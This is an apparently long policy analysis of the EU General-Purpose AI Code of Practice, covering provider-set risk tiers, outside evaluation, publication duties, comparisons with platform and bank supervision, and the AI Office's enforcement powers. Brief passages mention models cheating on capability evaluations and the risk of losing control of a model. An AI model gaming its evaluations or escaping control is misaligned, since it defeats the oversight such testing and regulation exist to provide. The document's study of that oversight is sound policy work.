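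Outside experts also have a narrower task than in the first draft. Under that draft, they might have reviewed the provider's Framework and its report on the model, and so could have told a company that its cyber tier was too high. Under the final text, the required outside evaluators test the model. They may find, for example, that it succeeds in 45% of hacking attempts, but their task does not include judging whether 50% was a sensible threshold for the tier.

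WITNESS blurs the difference between an evaluation and an audit. It regrets that the Code lacks a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation, yet credits the Code with requiring regular "third-party audits". The Code has no general requirement for outside audits of a provider's risk management.

Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, has compared general-purpose models to car engines, arguing that it makes more sense to regulate the engine than to certify separately every vehicle built around it. The comparison supports rules for models, but under the Code a provider can release a new model without the kind of approval that EU law requires a car maker to get from a national authority before selling a new type of car.

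Even so, the Code goes further than the Act. Recital 114 of the Act mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that its own tests are enough. The AI Office might not accept this as an adequate alternative, but a Signatory such as OpenAI could not make the same argument. On testing, "self-certification" would therefore describe a non-signatory better than a Signatory.

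### What experts thought in 2024

A survey published on the day the Code's first draft came out gives some evidence of how specialists viewed outside checks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports how 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons risks and discrimination rated 27 possible measures against four kinds of systemic risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, nuclear or similar threats, and harmful bias.

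The table gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that a measure would effectively reduce the risk.

| Measure | Agreement | Does the Code require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Yes |
| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Largely, through external evaluators, with exceptions |
| Outside assessment of how the company tests | 63–83% | No general requirement |
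| Risk committees, internal audit and similar structures | 59–79% | In part |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | No, the provider sets the limits |

Uuk and colleagues defined a third-party audit as an outside assessment that gives a judgement on the model's safety, "or input to a judgement". The Code's external evaluators fit this definition because they provide input, from which the provider draws the conclusion.

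The results support ALLAI's view that someone other than the provider should set limits, though the experts supported this less than they supported outside testing. The results do not show that experts wanted outsiders to replace the companies' own assessments, which scored about as well as audits. Nearly all the experts (98%) considered third-party audits technically feasible.

The survey has serious limitations as a guide to the Code. Only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry. The questions assumed that each measure would be legally required, well implemented and overseen by competent regulators, so the answers do not predict what happens when evaluators are scarce or a company chooses its own evaluators. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. The survey is also two years old, and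 it measures opinion and has no data on whether audits had made any model safer.

### Checks inside the company

A provider can reply that its conclusion does not come from the people who want to sell the model. Commitment 8 requires it to divide responsibility for systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of 28 October, identifies four roles:

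- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company manages risk
- risk ownership, which means managing the risks directly
- risk support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and checking on them
- risk assurance, which means giving the company's supervisory body a view on whether the whole process is adequate

The provider must describe this division in its Framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. In the cyber example, the head of the team that built the model might be responsible for managing the risk, a chief risk officer might check the hacking tests, and an internal auditor might tell the board that ten runs were too few.

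Separation matters most for the people who check others' work. A provider can satisfy Measure 8.1 by meeting a list of conditions, including that the executive in charge of support and monitoring is not also responsible for research or product development. The measure provides for assurance by an internal audit function or an equivalent, with outside assurance where appropriate. The European Commission found that Measure 8.1 needed more clarification than the other two measures, and the analysis includes a detailed checklist for implementing it. The checklist may make it easier to criticise a company whose auditor reports to the head of product, but its recommendations do not amend the Code.

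EU product law similarly allows a manufacturer to use an in-house testing body instead of an outside one for some procedures. That body must be a separate part of the company, take no part in designing or making the products it assesses, and be accredited by a national accreditation body. The Code includes part of the separation requirement but not the accreditation requirement.

Internal checks can catch careless work, and they create a record of disagreement that the AI Office could later ask to see. They are much less useful when the board itself wants the release, because the auditor and the product team depend on the same company and both lose if a competitor gets ahead. Commitment 8 therefore improves providers' self-assessment but does not replace it.

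### What the public gets to read

The change between drafts is clearest on publication. Under Measure 22 of the first draft, providers would have published their Frameworks and their reports on each model. They could have redacted passages that would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The third draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. CDT said this "makes non-disclosure the default, and information-sharing the exception".

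Measure 10.2 of the final text keeps that approach. A Signatory must publish a summarised version of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information. Under the first draft, publication was the default and a provider needed a reason to withhold anything. This change widened provider discretion more plainly than any other change to the drafts. It supports the complaint by the members of Parliament about public transparency, although the main shift had already happened in March.

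Much depends on what "necessary" means, and the provider is the first to decide. It could argue that publication is hardly ever necessary because the AI Office has the full documents and can assess the risk itself. Others could argue that outsiders notice things that companies and regulators miss. For example, other researchers can debate whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 71 hours only because METR published both figures. If such scrutiny improves risk assessment, a provider could hardly claim that publication is never necessary.

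Concern about this extended beyond civil society groups. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, called the third draft's "diminishing transparency requirements" a concern for smaller actors. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has a commercial interest in knowing how the developer tested that model.

WITNESS was more satisfied, partly because it read the Code generously. It welcomed a duty to produce "publicly accessible documentation" of a model's architecture and design, but the Code's model documentation form is not public. IAPP notes that providers need to share the information intended for the AI Office only when the authorities request it.

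The comparison with product law does little to support this complaint. A manufacturer that certifies its own product does not have to publish its technical documentation, and authorities normally see it only if they ask, whereas the AI Office receives a Signatory's Model Report without asking. Stricter product regimes do require more public information. The maker of a pacemaker must write a public summary of the device's safety and performance, and a notified body must validate it. Nobody has to validate a Signatory's summary before publication, and the Signatory may conclude that it need not publish one.

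Companies' current publications are also weak evidence of the effect of Measure 10.2. OpenAI might have published much the same summary to comply with California law, even without the Code.

### Which parts of the label fit

The term "self-certification" fits the decision to release. The provider judges whether its own model is safe enough, and no outside body has to agree before the model goes on the market.

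"Self-certification" is a poor description of the Code's testing requirements. A manufacturer that certifies its own product can do all the tests itself and keep the results private until an authority asks for them. A Signatory, by contrast, must normally let outsiders test a new flagship model and must send its reasoning to the regulator. Verfassungsblog calls the procedure for drawing up codes of practice "co-regulatory". That term captures the cooperation between companies and public authorities, but it describes how the Code was drawn up better than how a company applies it to a model.

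The term "self-certification" can understate the provider's freedom to set the standard. A toy maker that certifies its own toys must still meet lead limits it did not choose, whereas a Signatory chooses the level of risk it will accept and then, in effect, certifies that it has met its own limit. ALLAI's complaint about who sets the standard is therefore the strongest of the three. More outside testing would not resolve it, because even a perfect test can only show whether a model has reached a tier that the provider defined.

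The word "certification" is also misleading. A manufacturer that puts a CE mark on a product declares it compliant and accepts legal responsibility for that claim, whereas a company on the Commission's list of signatories has only promised to follow the Code. ALLAI expects signing to build consumer trust and give companies a competitive advantage, but a signature does not prove that a particular model is safe.

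## Could the Code prescribe thresholds and tests instead?

If providers have too much freedom to set their own limits, the Code could set them instead. AI companies argued against detailed rules throughout the drafting, but most of their objections concerned outside testers, paperwork, trade secrets and copyright. The drafts let providers decide what level of risk was acceptable, so companies had little reason to argue against a common level. Their case against a common level has to be inferred from their reasons for opposing narrower rules.

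### What the companies objected to

The short paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* has no named author, but the German parliament's lobby register shows that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent it to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). In it, Microsoft objected to rules that would lock in fast-changing safety practices and asked for measures that specify an outcome and leave the method open.

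It gives the persuasive example of the second draft, which expected providers to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours. A company that automated its adversarial testing and ran ten times as many attacks with a fifth of the staff time would look less careful than before under that rule. Google similarly warned in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that the draft's performance indicators would create perverse incentives.

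Trade associations were less specific. Fifteen of them, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, signed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), which called the third draft's requirements heavy and complicated but made no argument about thresholds or tests. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, complained of "burdensome external risk assessments", according to Euronews (2025). In an earlier statement on the second draft, CCIA Europe (2024) argued that the rushed drafting process could not produce a workable, lasting Code.

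Meta's objection was the broadest. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported. He did not identify those measures. He also endorsed other businesses' complaints of over-reach, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

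Some companies signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google worried about departures from copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. xAI called parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" but acknowledged that another part promotes AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Neither company complained about having to set risk tiers.

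Several of these organisations also wanted more legal certainty, which is hard to combine with more flexibility. Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler and closer to the law, but criticised its testing duties as very extensive and vaguely worded. Smaller companies may prefer fixed rules because they cannot afford to develop their own methods. ACT (2024), an association of app developers, asked for both flexible, proportionate rules and ready-made templates for risk assessment. A common threshold would make the duties less vague, but some of the same companies would probably call it too prescriptive.

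### Is the science too unsettled?

In April 2025, Microsoft described the science and standards of AI evaluation as "nascent" in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It argued that few outsiders could assess systemic risk at the model level, and that criteria for a valid external test were still being developed. It therefore wanted the Code to encourage but not require outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked enough expertise of its own, and a qualified assessor was available.

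METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol support Microsoft's description of the science. If the Code had set a tier at 50 hours, it would also have needed a rule for scoring cheating, and there is no consensus on which rule to use.

But if nobody can measure a risk well, neither can the provider, so a tier it sets itself may rest on evidence as weak as the evidence for a common tier. Uncertainty is also a good reason to get a second opinion. Under Microsoft's conditions, the company that built the model would have judged whether its own expertise was sufficient, and a company that overrates its expertise most needs an outside opinion.

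Giving companies time to develop their own limits had not produced clear ones by the time the Code appeared. CSET noted in July 2025 that almost none of the leading companies covered in recent assessments appeared to have defined thresholds for acceptable risk.

The argument is stronger for risks that depend heavily on how people use a model. Microsoft asked the drafters to take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list because the risk depends on the product built around the model, which makes it hard to measure in the model alone. The drafters kept it on the list, but a year later OpenAI's public summary still had no tier for it, so a common numerical tier would have been premature.

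### Would fixed tests go out of date?

Tests can become obsolete quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the month the Commission received the Code. At launch, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

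If the Code had defined a tier as solving 50% of FrontierMath Tier 4, the best model would have been far beyond it by September 2026, and the test could no longer have shown how much better the next model was. Mathematical ability is not one of the four specified risks, but tests of hacking or biology could become outdated in the same way.

FrontierMath also had errors in 42% of its problems, spread across every tier, which Epoch addressed in a corrected version in June 2026. If the same share of the Tier 4 problems had had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 58% on the original set. No model, however capable, could have reached a legal threshold of 60%.

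This is a strong argument against naming a benchmark in a rule that takes months to change, but it does not apply in the same way to a limit on harm. Suppose the Code had capped the yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. That limit would have meant the same thing in September 2026 as in July 2025. It would also have worked as a limit should, because a more capable model would be more likely to exceed it.

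Minimum procedures can also remain useful as models improve. The Code could require a company to repeat a test often enough to keep chance error below a set margin, or to report its results under each plausible scoring rule. It could also require a company to replace any test on which leading models score above 90%, which would have retired FrontierMath Tier 4 without an amendment to the Code. The Code already contains a few procedural numbers, such as the five random samples from each relevant evaluation. These still make sense when a new model appears, though some will need revision. For example, 20 business days may be too short to test models that can work alone for weeks.

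### Do models differ too much for common rules?

In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers objected to milestones set in advance, which "may or may not be relevant in a particular situation". They gave examples of how release methods differ. A provider that sells to businesses often has no direct access to its customers' data, so it cannot monitor everything they do. A provider that lets others run its model cannot keep monitoring it after retiring it. A provider of an open-source model could not comply with a rule requiring it to enforce licence terms on everyone who builds on the model.

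These examples show why the Code should not require the same safeguards from everyone. They are a much weaker argument against a common limit on harm, because a hospital whose computers stop working suffers the same harm whether the attacker downloaded the model or paid for a subscription. Two providers could meet the same limit differently. One might block suspicious accounts, while the other, which cannot withdraw its model once people have downloaded it, might have to release a less capable version.

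A common limit could therefore be harder for open models to meet, and their developers would have reason to object. But the difficulty would come from the risk of an irreversible release, which a provider should consider under its own criteria anyway.

### Can a code go beyond the Act?

Companies also argued that the Code could not lawfully impose some of the proposed duties. In its summary, Google accused the drafters of bringing back ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. The joint position paper asked for a clear line between measures that count towards compliance with the Act and extra measures that signatories would be encouraged to take.

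The Act leaves some room for more detail. Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board to ensure that a code covers "at least" the obligations for general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's research service points out (EPRS, 2025). That wording sets a minimum, but it does not mean that drafters may add whatever duties they like. A code is also voluntary, so a company can avoid any extra duty by not signing.

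The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Article 55 already requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a common threshold could explain what adequate mitigation means. A provider could dispute the number, but it would be harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover the subject. The Code could not, however, require the AI Office's permission before a model goes on sale, because the Act gives the AI Office no general power to approve models before release and a voluntary code cannot create one. That requirement would need new legislation.

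### Four ways to leave providers less discretion

The Code could set common tiers for every provider. Each company would choose its own tests, but all would have to act at the same level of capability. This would remove the mismatch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scales. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals for shared thresholds of severe risk. One of their examples was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group to develop or use chemical or biological weapons.

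The main weakness is that "meaningfully help" does not specify how much help counts. This makes it easier for governments to agree on the wording, but a company could still argue that its model helps only a little. If the threshold were too high, every provider could also cite it as official permission. The ministers wanted proposals in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, which ended without agreed thresholds.

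In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose numerical limits on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a limit might allow a model to raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend that companies use such limits to decide where to put their capability tiers, and then rely mainly on the tiers, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits eventually.

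A hypothetical calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the limit is an added risk of one in 1,000 per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If *N* groups attempt such an attack each year, and the model raises each group's chance of success by *d*, the added risk is roughly:

added risk ≈ *N* × *d*

Suppose testing suggests that *d* is one in 10,000. With five groups, the added risk is one in 2,000 and the model passes. With 20 groups, the added risk is one in 500, twice the limit. No test of the model can show how many groups there are, so a company that wanted to release it could choose the lower estimate. A numerical limit would still be an improvement, because the AI Office could challenge that estimate without also arguing about what "acceptable" means.

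*Minimum testing procedures.* The Code largely adopted the quality criteria proposed by Paskov and colleagues, omitting only portability. They also proposed an EU taskforce to develop standards for evaluations. Such a taskforce could specify how many times to run a test, how to score cheating and how much effort to put into elicitation, and revise these requirements as methods improved. This is probably the easiest option to introduce, and it would make companies' results easier to compare. But it would not address ALLAI's main complaint, which is about who sets the tiers, and some companies might do only the minimum.

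*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses licensing, under which a company would need a regulator's permission to deploy an advanced model, or even to develop one. Under a lighter version, the AI Office would approve each company's risk tiers and acceptance criteria in advance, and the company would apply them itself. The company could then no longer loosen a tier shortly before release and explain the change afterwards.

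To approve every Framework, the AI Office would need enough experts to judge them and would have to work fast enough that useful updates did not wait for months. Approval would also make the AI Office partly responsible for the result. If an approved tier proved too lenient, the company could say in its defense that the AI Office had accepted it.

### What platform audits add

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, also requires companies to judge the risks they create. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and minors. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, wording that is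 about as open as the Code's "appropriate".

The main difference is that Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's expense. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. The platform chooses the auditor, but an auditor may not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, work for it for more than ten consecutive years, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The Code does not require an audit of this kind and has nothing as specific about evaluators' fees.

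The case of Temu, an online marketplace, shows how much a company's own risk assessment can differ from an outsider's findings. In July 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Temu's October 2024 risk assessment was inaccurate because it relied on general industry information instead of details about Temu's own marketplace. Through a mystery shopping exercise, the Commission found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. The preliminary finding does not establish a breach, but an auditor who only checked whether Temu had followed its own procedure might have missed the problem.

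This evidence concerns one company. The Digital Services Act gives platforms no common unit of risk, so nobody can calculate how much their assessments differ in general or how much the auditors correct them.

The comparison with AI is weakest for rare disasters. A regulator can order 50 toys and count the dangerous ones, but it cannot observe a sample of biological attacks that a model made possible. A platform audit also covers a service that is already running, whereas a yearly audit of an AI company could arrive after the company had released several new models. Such an audit would be more useful for checking the Framework, which changes less often, than for checking each release decision. The Digital Services Act sets no level of acceptable risk either, so an auditor working under a similar rule for AI would have no official limit to apply.

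### What bank supervisors found

Banks also have a strong incentive to underestimate their own risk. EU law requires them to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count more than safe ones. A large bank may use its own models to calculate those weights if its supervisor approves the models first. A model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital and lend more.

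In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, published a comparison in which 32 large banks assessed the same loans to governments, banks and companies. Differences in practice could move an outlier's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, making it appear up to a fifth stronger or weaker than a bank at the benchmark with the same loans. Most banks were closer together.

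The European Central Bank later reviewed models that supervisors had already approved. In 200 investigations at 65 banks, completed in 2021, it found more than 5,000 deficiencies. Its corrections raised the risk-weighted assets under these models by about €275 billion, or 12%, which corresponds to €22 billion of extra capital at the 8% minimum. The models had understated risk-weighted assets, as would be expected from the banks' incentives, and the size of the correction shows that initial approval is not enough without later inspections.

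EU law now adds an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least a set percentage of the figure under the regulator's standard method. That percentage is 55% in 2026 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €55 billion in 2026 and €72.5 billion from 2030. Its minimum capital would be €4 billion under its own models, but the floor raises it to €4.4 billion in 2026 and €5.8 billion from 2030.

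For AI models, an equivalent floor might require certain safeguards whenever a model passed a common test, even if the provider's own assessment put it in a lower tier. The provider could still do more. But the banking floor depends on a standard method that works reasonably well, and no such method exists for the risk of losing control of a model. The common test would also need replacing as quickly as FrontierMath Tier 4 did.

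Bank supervisors have two further advantages. Borrowers default every year, so supervisors can compare a bank's predictions with what happened, whereas a provider estimating the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack may have no past cases to compare. A bank with too little capital can also usually raise more before it fails, whereas a provider that underestimates the danger of a model cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

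The Basel Committee's exercise would be easier to copy than the capital rules. The AI Office could give every Signatory the same test results for an invented model and ask which tier it would assign, what safeguards it would add and whether it would release the model. If nine companies restricted the hacking functions and one did not, the AI Office would know which company to examine first. It would not need an agreed threshold, and it would learn how the companies apply their criteria as well as how they word them. But it could not tell from the exercise whether all ten were too lenient.

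## What can the AI Office do when it disagrees with a provider?

Without common thresholds, the AI Office has to challenge providers' decisions one by one. It can demand information and test a model itself, and the Commission can then require safeguards, take the model off the market or impose a fine. But providers do not need approval from either before releasing a model, and neither has an express power to rewrite a provider's risk tier.

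### What the AI Office sees, and when

The AI Office gets a Signatory's unredacted Framework within five business days of the company approving it. Besides the deadline of two weeks before release, the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute sets an earlier deadline for approval, four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that its model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under Article 52 of the Act, the company must send that notification within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computation threshold, so the AI Office should have the Framework within about seven weeks of that point. Training a leading model often takes months, so the AI Office may be able to read the tiers and object to them before the company has finished the model.

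The Model Report comes much later, when the model goes on the market. If the company uses the extra 15 business days, the AI Office has only an interim report during that time. The interim report contains the company's justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results. The extra time depends on the company's good faith, which the Code does not define, so the AI Office could probably refuse the delay to a company that had misled it before.

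Measures 7.2 to 7.4 require the full report to contain what a reviewer needs to test the conclusion:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation
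- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out
- any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows

Comparing the risk with and without safeguards shows how much the company's conclusion depends on them. If the company rates the cyber risk as "critical" without safeguards and "moderate" with them, the AI Office knows to examine the safeguards first. If one of the listed conditions occurs after release, the company has to update its report under Measure 7.6 and can hardly claim that its original justification still stands.

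The company may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it to. This exception could matter for nuclear risk because an American company that tested its model on classified material might be unable to share the most informative results.

A Signatory must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. Measure 10.1 lets the AI Office ask for these, and for records of the key decisions in the risk assessment. The AI Office also receives incident reports, the first of which is due within two days if the model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

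The Code sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond to a Model Report, but a provider cannot treat the AI Office's silence as approval.

### The powers and their triggers

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office carries out most of the enforcement work, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. The table shows the condition for using each power under the Act, as amended in July 2026, and its accompanying procedural regulation.

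| Power | What must come first |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to assess whether the provider complies with the Act |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information from earlier requests, or an investigation of systemic risk at EU level; in both cases, consultation of the AI Board |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An Article 92 evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
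| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A finding that the step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | An offer from the provider during a structured dialogue |
| Interim measures (procedural regulation) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an initial finding of infringement |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to respond |

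The Commission does not have to use its powers in a fixed order. For example, it can start by evaluating a model if it is investigating a systemic risk. The structured dialogue, a formal discussion with the provider, is optional at every stage.

### Asking questions and testing the model

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Act sets no minimum or maximum period for the reply.

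A model provider must answer the AI Office's requests for information, and risks a fine for ignoring one or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A law firm's article on Mondaq contrasts this with the rules for AI systems, under which the AI Office can send a "simple" request that the recipient may ignore.

If the provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

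*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out this power in much more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, this procedural regulation of 20 July entered into force on 10 August. The Commission may request access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It may also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the test questions stay secret.

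This is deeper access than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the provider does not control what the Commission concludes. It also addresses a weakness of external testing under the Code, because the Commission rather than the provider chooses the experts. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Many of the best evaluators work with AI companies, so a strict approach would leave few to choose from.

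The Commission can select experts through an open call or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. A provider may object to an expert, but the Commission may end an appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. A provider therefore cannot easily delay a test by disputing who runs it.

Using these powers well takes skilled staff. Article 64 of the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entitles the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcement but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. When the drafters of the Safety and Security Chapter finished their work, they recommended a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

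### Requiring safeguards or withdrawal

Article 93(1)(a) of the AI Act lets the Commission ask providers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover general documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign providers. It does not mention Article 55, which sets out the duties on systemic risk, so the Commission cannot use it to make a provider reassess a risk or properly justify a risk tier.

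For systemic risk, the Commission has to use the other two points. It can require mitigation, such as limiting hacking functions to vetted users, but only after its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Neither a worrying Model Report nor an outside researcher's finding is enough by itself. The law does not define "serious and substantiated", but the phrase suggests that the Commission needs evidence specific to the model and does not have to prove that harm will probably occur.

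The text attaches no such condition to the more drastic power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On a literal reading, the Commission would have to test a model before ordering a new safeguard, though not before ordering a recall. But a court would be unlikely to accept a recall based on weak evidence, because EU law requires any measure to be proportionate. If a safeguard would be enough, the Commission would have to explain why it had chosen a recall.

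A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

The regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This is the nearest thing to a power to stop a release. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, one that appears justified at first sight. But the AI Office would rarely have the evidence in time, since the Model Report may not arrive until the day of release. To act before then, it would have to rely on the Framework,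 a whistleblower or what it knew about the company's earlier models.

A provider could also dispute the legal basis for interim bans. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim bans, and an implementing regulation cannot create a major new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only explains how to do so urgently. That reply is reasonable, but the first company to face an interim ban would probably test it in court.

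The provider has a right to be heard before most measures the AI Office takes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act takes its basic procedural rights from Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that article, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and allow at least ten working days for a response, unless the matter is too urgent.

### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €200 million.

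The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. When it sets the amount, it must take account of the provider's commitments under a code of practice. The article on fines does not require these commitments to lower the fine in every case, and a provider that signed the Code and then ignored it would have a weak claim to a reduction.

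The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* also describes the delay until August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. This delay probably matters less for systemic risk than it appears, because the leading companies have since replaced most of their flagship models from before August 2025. A model released in March 2026 does not benefit from the delay, even though the Commission had no enforcement powers when the model came out.

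### Who can prompt an investigation

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send it a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and must set out the facts and its reasons in the alert. The alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it gives the AI Office a clear reason to start an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

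Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89* sets out the formal right to complain held by companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that complaints can cover the systemic risk duties. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones. A start-up that depends on a model may be reluctant to accuse its supplier, and it will seldom know how the supplier set its risk tiers.

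The provider's own staff are more likely to know, and they can use a separate whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports. A hospital that only uses a chatbot, or a charity that studies AI risk, has no equivalent channel, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Such an organisation can still write to the AI Office or the scientific panel, but it has no formal status as a complainant.

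### Can the AI Office reject a tier as too high?

The AI Office can reject the provider's tier as evidence that the provider complies with the Act, but it cannot replace it with its own. The legal consequences depend on whether the provider has broken its own Framework, the Code or Article 55.

Suppose a company sets the threshold for its cyber tier at a 70% success rate on a hacking test. If its model scores 75% and the company releases it without the safeguards planned for that tier, the company has broken its Framework. The AI Office can show this from the company's own documents. The Framework is not law, but Measure 1.2 commits a Signatory to implementing it, so the company has also broken the Code.

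If the model scores 60%, the company has followed its Framework. The AI Office may still conclude that the tier does not satisfy Measure 4.1, because the company has not justified the tier or because the tier is not "appropriate". The company would then have failed to meet the Code. The AI Office may monitor adherence to the Code under Article 89, but Article 101 allows fines for breaches of the Act, not of the Code. The main consequence is that the company can no longer use the Code as evidence that it has dealt with the risk properly, and must show this another way.

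To impose a fine, the Commission therefore has to show that the company breached its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It could argue that the assessment was flawed, for example by showing that the company set its tier at 70% without considering how much damage a criminal could do with a model that succeeds 60% of the time. Or it could argue that the company's safeguards leave too much risk, regardless of how well the company reasoned.

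Challenging a provider's assessment is much easier than challenging its choice of risk tier, because the Commission only has to identify a serious flaw, such as missing evidence or an unsupported assumption. But the provider can then fix its reasoning and keep the tier. To stop a provider that has argued carefully for a lenient tier, the Commission would have to take a position on how much risk is acceptable.

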